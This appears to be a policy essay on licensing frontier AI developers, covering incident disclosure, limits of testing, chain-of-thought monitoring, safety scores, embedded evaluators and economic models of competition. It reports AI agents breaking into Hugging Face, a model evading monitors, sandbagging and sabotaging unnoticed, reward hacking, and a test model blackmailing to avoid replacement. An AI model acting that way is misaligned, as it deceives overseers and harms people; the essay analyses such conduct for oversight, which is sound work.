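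Much of the danger also arises before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's controls as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

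Employees could tell outsiders about such things if they felt free to. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Employees who are afraid to speak are a poor source of information for a regulator, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

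### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The delay did not come from a lack of evidence, since METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had taken part and that the wider group had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

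ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists access to an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face revelations, but this doesn't show how long the disclosure was delayed. A third case suggests that delays can be much longer. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, so the earliest of these breaches may have been three or four months old when the public heard of them. Anthropic may have known about the breaches before it disclosed them, so the disclosure date sets only an upper limit on how long it took to notice them.

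Shortcuts that never come to light weaken the threat of losing a licence far more than a delay of days or even months in discovering the others. The victim of an intrusion has its own reasons to investigate, but a skipped precaution usually harms nobody. Suppose outsiders learn of a shortcut only when it leads to an intrusion, and one shortcut in twenty does so within a year. Even if every intrusion comes to light within a week, the chance of detection is then only one in twenty, which deters only a sole developer.

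According to ITPro, the State of California alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. If that figure is roughly right, only a small share of the incidents made the news.

### Whether good behaviour will last

Testing cannot rule out rare failures, even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 18,000 would have only a 5% chance of completing 54,000 test tasks without a serious failure. Testers who saw such a record could therefore be fairly confident that the model's rate is lower. But at a rate just below 1 in 18,000, a service handling ten million tasks a day would still have about 550 serious failures daily.

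The calculation also covers only tasks like the ones in the test. It cannot show what a model would do when it first gains real control over something dangerous, because neither outside testers nor the developer can create that situation without taking the risk they want to measure. The threat of not renewing a licence also fails here, because it works only if the regulator can observe how safe a developer is, even if she cannot prove it.

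Developers try to narrow this gap by monitoring models while they work. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitoring system can search it for signs of bad intent. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

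OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it saw no sign of the model hiding messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that Astra keeps more closely to what its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

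That last figure is hard to interpret once monitorability has changed, because the number of flags is the amount of misbehaviour multiplied by the share that the monitor catches. If Sol misbehaved 10 times in every 1,000 tasks and the monitor caught 80% of cases, there would be 8 flags. Astra's 4 flags could then mean 5 cases with the monitor still catching 80%, or 10 cases with it catching only 40%. OpenAI's other alignment tests favour the first reading, but it can't be confirmed from the flags alone. Tomek Korbak, one of the three employees OpenAI later dismissed, wrote when the results came out that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", as The Stack reported.

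METR found Sol's frequent cheating somewhat reassuring, because it was overt and OpenAI had caught and shared similar incidents, which suggested that worse tendencies would also be visible. A later model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, since it might have learned to hide them. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well) on Gray Swan's tracker, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Outsiders cannot tell from the score whether the model has become more honest or better at recognising the scenarios.

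### What published safety scores measure

The AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to score whole companies. Seven experts graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale with a maximum of 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Answered the survey | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | C+ | D+ | B+ |
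| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | C+ | D | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | F | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | F | F | D− |

These scores depend heavily on disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including one that records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Only four of the 37 are results on outside safety benchmarks. The institute cannot verify companies' claims and assumes that their official reports are truthful. The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Answering may have raised their grades, or companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, and the index cannot distinguish between these explanations.

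The index supports a rough division into tiers, such as between companies that publish a framework and let outsiders test their models and companies that do neither. It is much less reliable for finer comparisons. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same letter grades for risk assessment and existential safety, the two areas closest to catastrophic risk, so Anthropic's lead comes from the other four areas. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see whether they disagreed by more than the 0.38 points that separate the two companies.

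University researchers compile another index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only disclosure. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers had changed some of the criteria, so companies may not have become that much more secretive. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that leading laboratories are disclosing less, and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

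Gray Swan avoids the problem by testing the models itself for its tracker, but its results do not produce a single ranking either. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes in 62.8% of cases, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's best models. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. A regulator licensing the three safest companies would get a different list from each test.

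### The case that outsiders are gaining ground

Outside evaluators had much better terms at the end of 2026 than in the middle of the year. METR tested Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

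OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, including anything it could not check. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and reward hacking. Both projects study things that an outsider with access only to the finished model could not.

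Critics say OpenAI is giving evaluators less than it promised, because Altman had spoken of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff and it expects to deepen its relationships with them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

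The evaluators are also not fully independent. Companies choose who examines them and can end a voluntary arrangement. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work of one evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group.

Embedded evaluators mainly make hidden facts observable, but a regulator still needs evidence to show a judge. OpenAI's programme could help with this, because the company told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that evaluators can obtain statements from it about things they have learned informally. If such a statement is signed and later proves false, a court can use it as evidence.

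Two other methods are further from producing proof. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations instead of its answers, which could in principle reveal hidden aims. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, will do this during training. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index objected that "detection is not prevention", and a regulator would also need to know how often the method is wrong. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An auditor can check that the argument covers every listed risk and that the developer ran the tests it cites. But whether those tests justify the conclusion is a matter of judgement, and the company's experts may well disagree with the regulator's.

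### What a licence could enforce today

The following conditions rely on evidence that already exists or that a developer could readily be made to keep.

| Licence condition | Evidence for a court | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework with numerical thresholds | The document | Whether the thresholds are right |
| Run named tests before wide internal use, and again on the version released | Test logs, access logs, a hash of the weights | Whether the model recognised the tests |
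| Report incidents within a set time of discovering them | Internal messages and the date of the report | Incidents the company never discovers |
| Admit an evaluator chosen by the regulator, with private interviews and no veto on findings | Access logs, the contract | What the evaluator overlooks |
| Report safety staff and the computing power they use | Payroll and usage records | The quality of their work |
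| Apply listed security controls and commission break-in tests | Inspection and test reports | Attacks that nobody tried |

A licence could also set a maximum score on a dangerous-capability test, but whether a model passed would depend on how the limit was worded. If the limit were a time horizon of 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below it if cheating counted as failure and far above it if cheating counted as success. The licence would have to specify the test, how it is scored and who runs it, and the regulator would need new tests as models learned to recognise the old ones.

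Regulators cannot yet require that a model's aims stay the same in new circumstances, but they can limit what the model can do, for example by barring it from certain computer systems or requiring a person to approve certain actions. Inspectors can check these restrictions without knowing the model's aims, but the restrictions protect the public only while the model cannot get around them.

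## What happens to unmeasured safety when developers compete on measured safety?

Developers that compete for customers have a reason to improve the safety scores that outsiders can see. The effect on unmeasured safety depends on whether improving those scores makes other safety work harder or easier. For example, a company that wants a better refusal rate may move people away from investigating odd behaviour in training, which improves the score but makes unmeasured safety worse. If those people instead find a better way to train the model, both the score and unmeasured safety improve. Licensing more developers can strengthen either effect.

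### The teacher's two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure what a worker produces. It starts with schools that pay teachers according to their pupils' test results. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Some teachers may also cheat, as a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave her pupils answers to state test questions to improve her own rating.

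In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The agent puts more effort into each task until the extra reward no longer outweighs the extra burden. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, for instance because both take up the same working day. They are complements if effort on one makes effort on the other easier. Rewarding teachers for test results therefore reduces the teaching that tests miss if the two kinds of teaching are substitutes, and increases it if they are complements.

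The model also assumes that people do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point. Without that assumption, there would be no unmeasured teaching to lose when measured and unmeasured teaching are substitutes.

### One developer with two kinds of safety work

Suppose a frontier developer puts effort $m$ into measured safety and $u$ into unmeasured safety. It earns $a$ for each unit of $m$, mainly from customers who compare scores, and $b$ for each unit of $u$. The reward $b$ stands for everything else that makes a developer careful, such as the convictions of its staff or the fear of losing its future profits. The total cost of the effort is

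$$\frac{m^2+u^2}{2}+\gamma mu.$$

The number $\gamma$, between −1 and 1, is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. The developer increases each kind of effort until the reward equals the extra cost:

$$a=m+\gamma u,\qquad b=u+\gamma m.$$

Substituting $m=a-\gamma u$ into the second equation gives

$$u=\frac{b-\gamma a}{1-\gamma^2},\qquad\text{and likewise}\qquad m=\frac{a-\gamma b}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

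When $b=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, raising $a$ from 2 to 3 doubles measured effort from 1.33 to 2.67 and halves unmeasured effort from 1.33 to 0.67. When $\gamma=-0.5$, the same rise increases measured effort from 4 to 5.33 and unmeasured effort from 4 to 4.67. When $\gamma=0$, unmeasured effort stays at 2 whatever customers pay for scores.

Measured and unmeasured safety are substitutes when engineers tune a model for one test. Engineers who spend a month writing training examples that resemble the test's questions can't spend that month finding out why the model behaved strangely in an earlier run. The two could be complements when a company builds a tool that records and searches everything an AI agent does. The company might build it to do better in published tests of agents, and its staff could then use it to find faults that no test covers.

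### More rivals and stronger rewards

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has no competing firms, so this extension to market structure is only an illustration. Suppose customers move to developers with better scores, and rewards and costs are both per customer. A monopolist has no rivals to win customers from. With $n$ equal developers, each one's rivals hold a share $1-1/n$ of the market, so let the reward for measured safety be $a=4(1-1/n)$ and keep $b$ at 2.

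| Licensed developers | Reward $a$ | Substitutes: measured | Substitutes: unmeasured | Complements: measured | Complements: unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.22 | 0.89 | 4.89 | 4.44 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 5.33 | 4.67 |
| Very many | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 6.67 | 5.33 |

With substitutes, a regulator that watched only the scores would conclude that every new licence made the industry safer. It would be right if overall safety were the sum of the two kinds, which rises from 2 with one developer to 3.33 with four. But if neglecting either kind is enough to cause a disaster, overall safety depends on the smaller of the two. That figure is highest with two developers, at 1.33, and falls to zero with very many.

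The table assumes that costs arise per customer. If a developer instead pays for safety work once per model, its reward also depends on how many customers it has and is proportional to $(n-1)/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of developers. That is zero for one developer, 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, so competition on scores is strongest with two developers and weakens with each further licence.

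The table also keeps $b$ fixed, although a developer with more rivals usually has less future profit to protect. Suppose going from two developers to four halves the profit per customer, so $b$ falls from 2 to 1. Unmeasured effort then drops from 1.33 to zero with substitutes. With complements it also falls, from 4 to 3.33, so helpful spillovers from measured work don't guarantee that a larger industry takes more care.

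Bénabou and Tirole's *Bonus Culture* (2016) formally models employers competing for skilled workers who do several tasks. A single employer keeps bonuses too weak. As competition increases, that problem shrinks, but bonuses for the most skilled workers become too strong, and total welfare first rises and then falls. The model shows that an intermediate amount of competition can be best when some work goes unmeasured, but because it is about pay, it can't be used to determine how many AI developers would be best.

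### Whether safety work is a substitute or a complement

Nobody appears to have estimated $\gamma$ for a frontier developer. Evidence from other industries mostly suggests that measured and unmeasured effort are substitutes. Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*). When the workers received a bonus for each piece they made, they produced more at the expense of quality, which earned no bonus.

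Nursing homes responded similarly when the US government published some of their quality scores. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that published scores improved while unpublished ones deteriorated. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut staff or other inputs, which suggests that they shifted effort from unpublished to published measures. Customers had also begun to choose homes partly by the published scores. In testimony to the US Senate, Lu (2023) warned that healthcare providers may also select patients who will improve their results. AI developers can similarly improve their results by choosing which tests to publish. The evidence from hospitals is less clear, since Colla and co-authors found little correlation between different measures of quality within the same hospital.

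The same shift can occur in machine learning. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models contests in which participants divide their effort between creative work, which the organiser wants, and mechanical work that only inflates the score. Generative AI has made the mechanical work easy. The paper uses code from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, to describe contestants who put too much effort into mechanical work. They resemble developers competing on a benchmark, except that a developer also has to sell a working product.

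Results from training AI models are more mixed. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model acting as the email agent of a fictional company discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as by blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate assessment that the training had not targeted. In a longer account, Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

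Other training improved both measured and unmeasured safety. Anthropic also trained the model on documents about its constitution, which sets out the values the model should have, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The model's behaviour improved even though this material looked nothing like the tests. In another experiment, Anthropic found that after a preparatory stage of training, practice on simple one-question conversations carried over to complicated tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

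Work on one kind of safety may also have no consistent effect on another. *The Missing Half* (2026) examined harmful things that models do during their own training, such as manipulating recorded results. Teaching a model to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, did not necessarily reduce this behaviour, and weakening its refusals did not consistently increase it. A developer that competed on refusal rates might therefore gain no protection against these risks, and might lose some if it moved staff away from reducing them.

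These experiments compare training methods, whereas $\gamma$ describes a whole company's costs, but they suggest that $\gamma$ depends partly on the developer's own decisions. A developer that needs a better score by next month will prefer the method that raises it at the lowest cost, which may well be training on near-copies of the test. Stronger competition could therefore push developers towards the methods that help least with unmeasured safety.

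The choice of test matters too. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that benchmarks influence where research effort and funding go, and questions whether safety benchmarks set the right incentives. It recommends tests that control for a model's general capabilities. Without that control, a developer could improve its safety score just by building a more capable model, which may be more dangerous in other ways.

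### When price is easier to see than safety

Customers also compare price, which is much easier to observe than safety. *Monopolistic Competition when Price and Quality are not Perfectly Observable* (Dranove and Satterthwaite, 1992) models a market in which manufacturers choose both price and quality, while buyers find it costly to search among sellers and observe both imperfectly. Better information about either price or quality can raise or lower welfare. Clearer prices lower welfare when they make firms compete so hard on price, relative to quality, that the firms choose far too little quality.

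Ordinary pricing arithmetic gives a simple illustration of how this can happen. Suppose a firm has $D$ customers, loses $d_p$ of them for each unit it adds to its price, and gains $d_q$ for each unit of extra quality. Its best profit margin is $D/d_p$. Extra quality costs $c'(s)$ for each existing customer and attracts $d_q$ new ones, each of whom brings in that margin. The firm therefore raises quality until

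$$c'(s)=\frac{d_q}{d_p}.$$

If quality $s$ costs $s^2/2$ per customer, and customers respond half as strongly to quality as to price, the firm chooses quality 0.5. A comparison website that made customers twice as sensitive to price would reduce it to 0.25. Customers would still respond to quality as strongly as before, but each customer it attracted would bring in less profit.

AI companies publish exact prices, and customers can compare capability scores almost as easily. Safety is much harder to compare. If a developer cuts safety work to lower its price or release a better model sooner, customers see the lower price or the better model but not the reduction in safety.

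Reducing the number of developers would not necessarily help. With fewer rivals, customers are less likely to leave over either price or safety. If both responses halve, $d_q/d_p$ and quality stay the same. The problem in this example is that customers cannot fully observe safety, so the direct remedy is to make it easier to observe, provided that any new measure captures it well.

### Weaker rewards or better tests

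Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward for the measured task. With the cost function used here and a test free of random error, their formula becomes

$$a^*=B_1-\gamma B_2,$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the regulator gains from a unit of measured and unmeasured safety. If both are 3, the best reward is 1.5 with $\gamma=0.5$ and 4.5 with $\gamma=-0.5$. In the illustration, two developers already create a reward of 2. If the tasks are substitutes, that is more competition on scores than the regulator wants. If they are complements, even a market with very many developers provides too little.

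Sometimes it is best not to reward measured performance at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and time spent on one task is taken from the other, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. A licensed monopolist with secure profits and no need to compete on safety scores is in a similar position to the builder on a fixed price.

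This works only if the builder takes some care without a bonus, and the same is true of a developer. If $b$ is zero and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the developer puts no effort into unmeasured safety however weak the competition, so a regulator that licensed a monopolist would lose measured safety without gaining any unmeasured safety. With complements and $b$ at zero, unmeasured effort is two thirds of $a$, and only competition on measured safety produces it. The case for weakening competition on scores therefore requires both that the two kinds of safety are substitutes and that the developer has motives of its own.

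A regulator could also weaken this competition by keeping scores secret. But customers would still compare price and capabilities, so developers might shift the effort they saved to those rather than to unmeasured safety. Publishing only whether a developer has passed would keep some of the pressure. Suppose four developers must each reach 1.33 in measured safety and gain nothing from doing better. If measured and unmeasured safety are substitutes, each developer then supplies $2-0.5\times1.33=1.33$ of unmeasured safety, twice as much as before and the same as in a market with two developers. *Bonus Culture* finds that a cap on bonuses can similarly restore balance, though it may cause other distortions. The drawback of a pass mark is that no developer has a reason to exceed it.

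Better measurement can achieve more. Suppose a new test captures a share $\varphi$ of unmeasured effort, so that customers now reward that effort with $\varphi a$ in addition to $b$. The formula becomes

$$u=\frac{b+(\varphi-\gamma)a}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Once $\varphi$ is as large as $\gamma$, stronger competition no longer reduces this effort. With four developers and $\gamma=0.5$, a test that captures a quarter of the effort raises it from 0.67 to 1.67, and a test that captures half raises it to 2.67. In the original table, cutting the number of developers from four to two raised the effort only to 1.33, and a monopolist supplied 2. If a test this good is available, a regulator gains more by introducing the test than by withdrawing licences.

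However, the test has to capture care that lasts after the inspector leaves. Chen and Dillender, in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that American nursing homes respond strategically to inspections by increasing staffing, admitting fewer people and temporarily discharging more residents. Self-reported figures can be misleading as well. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites research that found that nursing homes substantially under-reported at least some measures. An AI regulator would therefore do better to run tests itself, at times the developer can't predict, and to keep some questions secret. Anthropic's separate assessment supports this, because it found that a lower blackmail rate had not brought a general improvement.

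Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weaker incentives for the second, even if both are equally able. A government could apply this to AI by paying a separate institute a fixed grant for safety research that no benchmark rewards. It could also require each developer to keep a safety team whose staff and computing power the company may not divert to test preparation. If this separation stopped measured and unmeasured safety work from competing for resources, $\gamma$ would be zero and unmeasured effort would stay at 2 for any number of developers.

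However, developers can't move all unmeasured safety work to a separate team. The engineers who run a large training job usually decide whether to stop it when something looks wrong, and they are under pressure to finish it.

### Customers who want safer models

Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues that competition favours safety when customers understand the risks and can choose among models that differ in safety, capability and price. He expects a large company choosing between equally capable models to prefer the demonstrably safer one, and suggests that executives may be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than some versions of ChatGPT for this reason. He also expects insurers and company boards to examine the risks before signing a contract. Disclosure rules such as California's SB 53 should help customers, but Frazier concedes that consumers still lack enough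 choice, because OpenAI has about 60% of the consumer AI market.

The nursing-home evidence supports only part of this argument. Customers in Lu's study did respond to published scores. But Cheng (2023), in *Demand for Quality in the Presence of Information Frictions*, found that average demand for quality in Californian nursing homes was very low, even though a home whose quality was one standard deviation better had 2% lower mortality over 90 days. Both findings could hold if customers respond to published scores and those scores are a poor guide to which homes keep people alive. Large companies that buy AI have more expertise than most families choosing a nursing home, but a "demonstrably" safer model is one with better measured safety, so their informed demand increases $a$ and not $b$.

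*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) presents the opposing view that competitive pressure may lead developers to skimp on safety research, and that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. The two views are compatible if they concern different parts of safety. For example, customers may reward a developer for preventing data leaks while it cuts safety research that they never hear about.

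Even perfectly informed customers would undervalue safety that protects other people. The precaution in the earlier example cost 4 and was worth 100 to society because it made a catastrophe less likely. If the developer's customers would bear 2% of the harm, the precaution is worth only 2 to all of them together, so they won't pay 4 for it. They would pay only if they bore at least 4% of the harm. Each customer can also leave the others to pay, because one company's choice of supplier hardly changes how careful the developer is.

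Even an accurate, widely published score for resistance to biological misuse could therefore earn a developer little from its customers. If developers need the same staff to improve this resistance and the safety that customers do want, they can end up doing less work on resistance as competition for customers grows, just as they do with unmeasured safety. But a regulator can measure resistance to misuse, so she can reward it or require it in the licence. Liability could also help. If business customers had to pay part of the damage when a model they use harms somebody else, they would have a reason to ask about that harm, though this incentive is limited because no company can pay more than it owns.

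Frazier acknowledges that having more laboratories may make the worst outcomes more likely, including loss of control over an AI system and theft of a model's weights. He accepts this because he considers the harm from a concentrated market certain and the harm from a new technology only potential. Certainty alone doesn't settle the comparison, since a 1% chance of losing 10,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 100. In his main historical example, the American telegraph company Western Union gave customers poor service for decades until a new technology provided an alternative. Society might not get a similar chance to recover from a catastrophe on the scale that worries regulators.

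## Does a regulator learn more from several developers than from one?

Suppose a developer tells the regulator it needs nine months to repair a fault in its monitoring. If that developer holds the only licence, she has little to check this against and can't tell whether the problem is hard or the company is slow. If three other developers repaired the same fault in two months, she has good reason to doubt the claim, even if she can't prove that anyone was careless. Economists call judging one firm by the results of similar firms yardstick comparison. The comparison gives her a reason to issue several licences even if competition doesn't make developers more careful.

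### Shleifer's yardstick

A monopoly whose regulator simply covers its costs has little reason to reduce them. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed paying each firm according to the costs of identical firms instead of its own. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, set out the rule for $n$ firms that each serve a separate market. Firm $i$ must charge the average of the other firms' unit costs,

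$$p_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}c_j,$$

and the regulator also pays it the average of what the others spent on reducing their costs. Nothing a firm does changes its own price or payment, so it keeps whatever it saves. It therefore invests in lower costs until another pound spent would save only a pound. The regulator doesn't need to understand the technology, because she only has to see what the firms spent and what their costs turned out to be.

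Shleifer compared his scheme to Medicare, the American public insurance programme, which in 1983 began paying hospitals a flat rate for each diagnosis, based on national average costs. Tangerås (2002) recounts in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* that the average stay fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, with no sign that patients went home sicker. Critics still feared that hospitals would reduce the quality of care, because the scheme rewarded only low costs. In Tangerås's model, the regulator cannot verify quality but receives a rough signal of it. Comparing firms then raises expected quality, because the regulator can leave them less profit in return for revealing their costs and spends part of the saving on quality.

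An AI regulator could apply Shleifer's rule to deadlines by requiring each developer to repair a fault in the average time the others took. No developer could then extend its own deadline by working slowly.

Shleifer's comparison works only if the firms are similar, but they need not compete with each other. A state with a single licensee could therefore compare it with developers abroad, if foreign regulators shared what they knew. It could also compare the developer's current conduct with its past conduct. Armstrong and Sappington note that watching one firm repeatedly can replace watching several, but only in stable conditions, and frontier AI changes with every model.

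### A better chance of finding a good developer

A second firm may also turn out to be better than the first. Auriol and Laffont (1992), in *Regulation by Duopoly*, weigh this sampling effect, together with the yardstick effect, against the fixed costs that a second firm duplicates. (A third advantage arises when each extra unit costs a firm more than the last, so that two firms can produce a given amount more cheaply than one.)

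Suppose each developer's cost of reaching a given level of safety is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ costs exceed $x$ is $(1-x)^n$, so the expected lowest cost is

$$\int_0^1(1-x)^n\,dx=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

| Licensed developers | Expected lowest cost | Gain from the last licence | Expected highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
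| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

On this basis alone, the regulator should issue an $n$th licence only if the fixed cost it duplicates is below $1/[n(n+1)]$. She should stop at four developers if the fixed cost is 0.04, at two if it is 0.1, and at one if it is above 0.17. Fixed costs are large in this industry. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* argues that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it most cheaply, because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap.

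The lowest cost matters only if the best developer serves everybody or shares its method. If each licensee keeps its own method, the average cost stays at 0.50 however many there are, and the highest cost rises as more are licensed. The developer with the highest cost has the most to gain from cutting safety, and it may determine how safe the public is.

The regulator can also get the benefit of sampling without issuing more licences, by inviting many applications and accepting the best. In Armstrong and Sappington's simple model, this contest does better than either a regulated monopoly or an unregulated duopoly. It works less well when nobody can verify safety, because the company that promises the most safety for the least money may be the one that plans to do the least to provide it. The regulator also has no other licensed developer to compare the winner with afterwards.

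Auriol and Laffont find that the firms' private information is a reason to choose two firms if the regulator decides the number before the firms discover their costs, and one firm if she decides afterwards. This is probably because she can then make the firms compete to be chosen, and they compete harder for a single place. AI looks closer to the first case, since no developer yet knows what it will cost to make its next few generations of models safe.

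### Catching a developer that cuts safety

An invented example shows how much comparing developers could add to deterrence. Each year the regulator gives every developer a safety score that depends on its care, its luck, and how hard that year's models were to make safe. The difficulty is the same for all developers. Difficulty and luck are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 points and 1 point, and cutting safety lowers a developer's score by one point. The regulator investigates any developer whose score is so low that a careful developer would do as badly only one year in twenty, and she always finds out whether it cut safety.

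With one developer, the regulator can compare the score only with its usual level, so she often mistakes a hard year for carelessness, or carelessness for a hard year. With $n$ developers, she can compare each one's score with the average of the others. This cancels out the difficulty they share, and the standard deviation of the difference falls from 3.2 to $\sqrt{1+1/(n-1)}$.

The last column uses the condition from the running example, in which $n$ developers share earnings of 12 a year and each saves 4 by cutting safety. Each developer stays safe if its chance of being caught is at least $n/27$.

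| Licensed developers | Standard deviation | Chance of catching a cut | Chance needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 9% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 17% | 7% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 20% | 11% |
| 6 | 1.1 | 23% | 22% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 24% | 37% |

By comparing developers with one another, the regulator can license up to six and still deter them all. Without comparison, the chance of detection would stay at 9%, which is enough to deter only two. The second licence brings most of the improvement in detection, while the chance of detection needed for deterrence keeps rising as each developer's profit shrinks. If the regulator also used comparison to reduce their profits, as Shleifer intended, developers would have less to lose and she would need an even higher chance of detection.

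### When the comparison fails

If all the developers in the example cut safety at once, their scores fall together and each looks normal beside the others. The chance of an investigation drops to 5%, too low to deter even two developers, so each does best to cut safety as long as the rest do. This can happen without a conspiracy, because companies with similar methods may all neglect the same thing without noticing. A regulator who looks only at differences between their scores would miss the problem.

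Deliberate collusion is worse. Armstrong and Sappington describe schemes in which the regulator checks one firm's report against another's. Suppose the state reimburses two developers for a security upgrade that costs each of them either 2 or 6, and that their costs match four times in five. A developer whose upgrade costs 2 could gain 4 by claiming 6. To prevent this, the regulator can give a developer that claims 6 a bonus of 1.33 if the other also claims 6, and a fine of 5.33 if the other claims 2. If the other developer reports honestly, an honest high-cost developer and a dishonest low-cost one both break even on average. But the scheme rewards collusion, because two developers that always claim 6 both collect the bonus every time.

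The fine also has to grow as the developers' costs become less alike. If the costs match 51% of the time, the fine has to be 102, which a company may be unable to pay. But close similarity doesn't help against firms that collude. Armstrong and Sappington cite a finding by Tangerås that yardstick comparison of colluding firms becomes almost worthless as their private information becomes identical.

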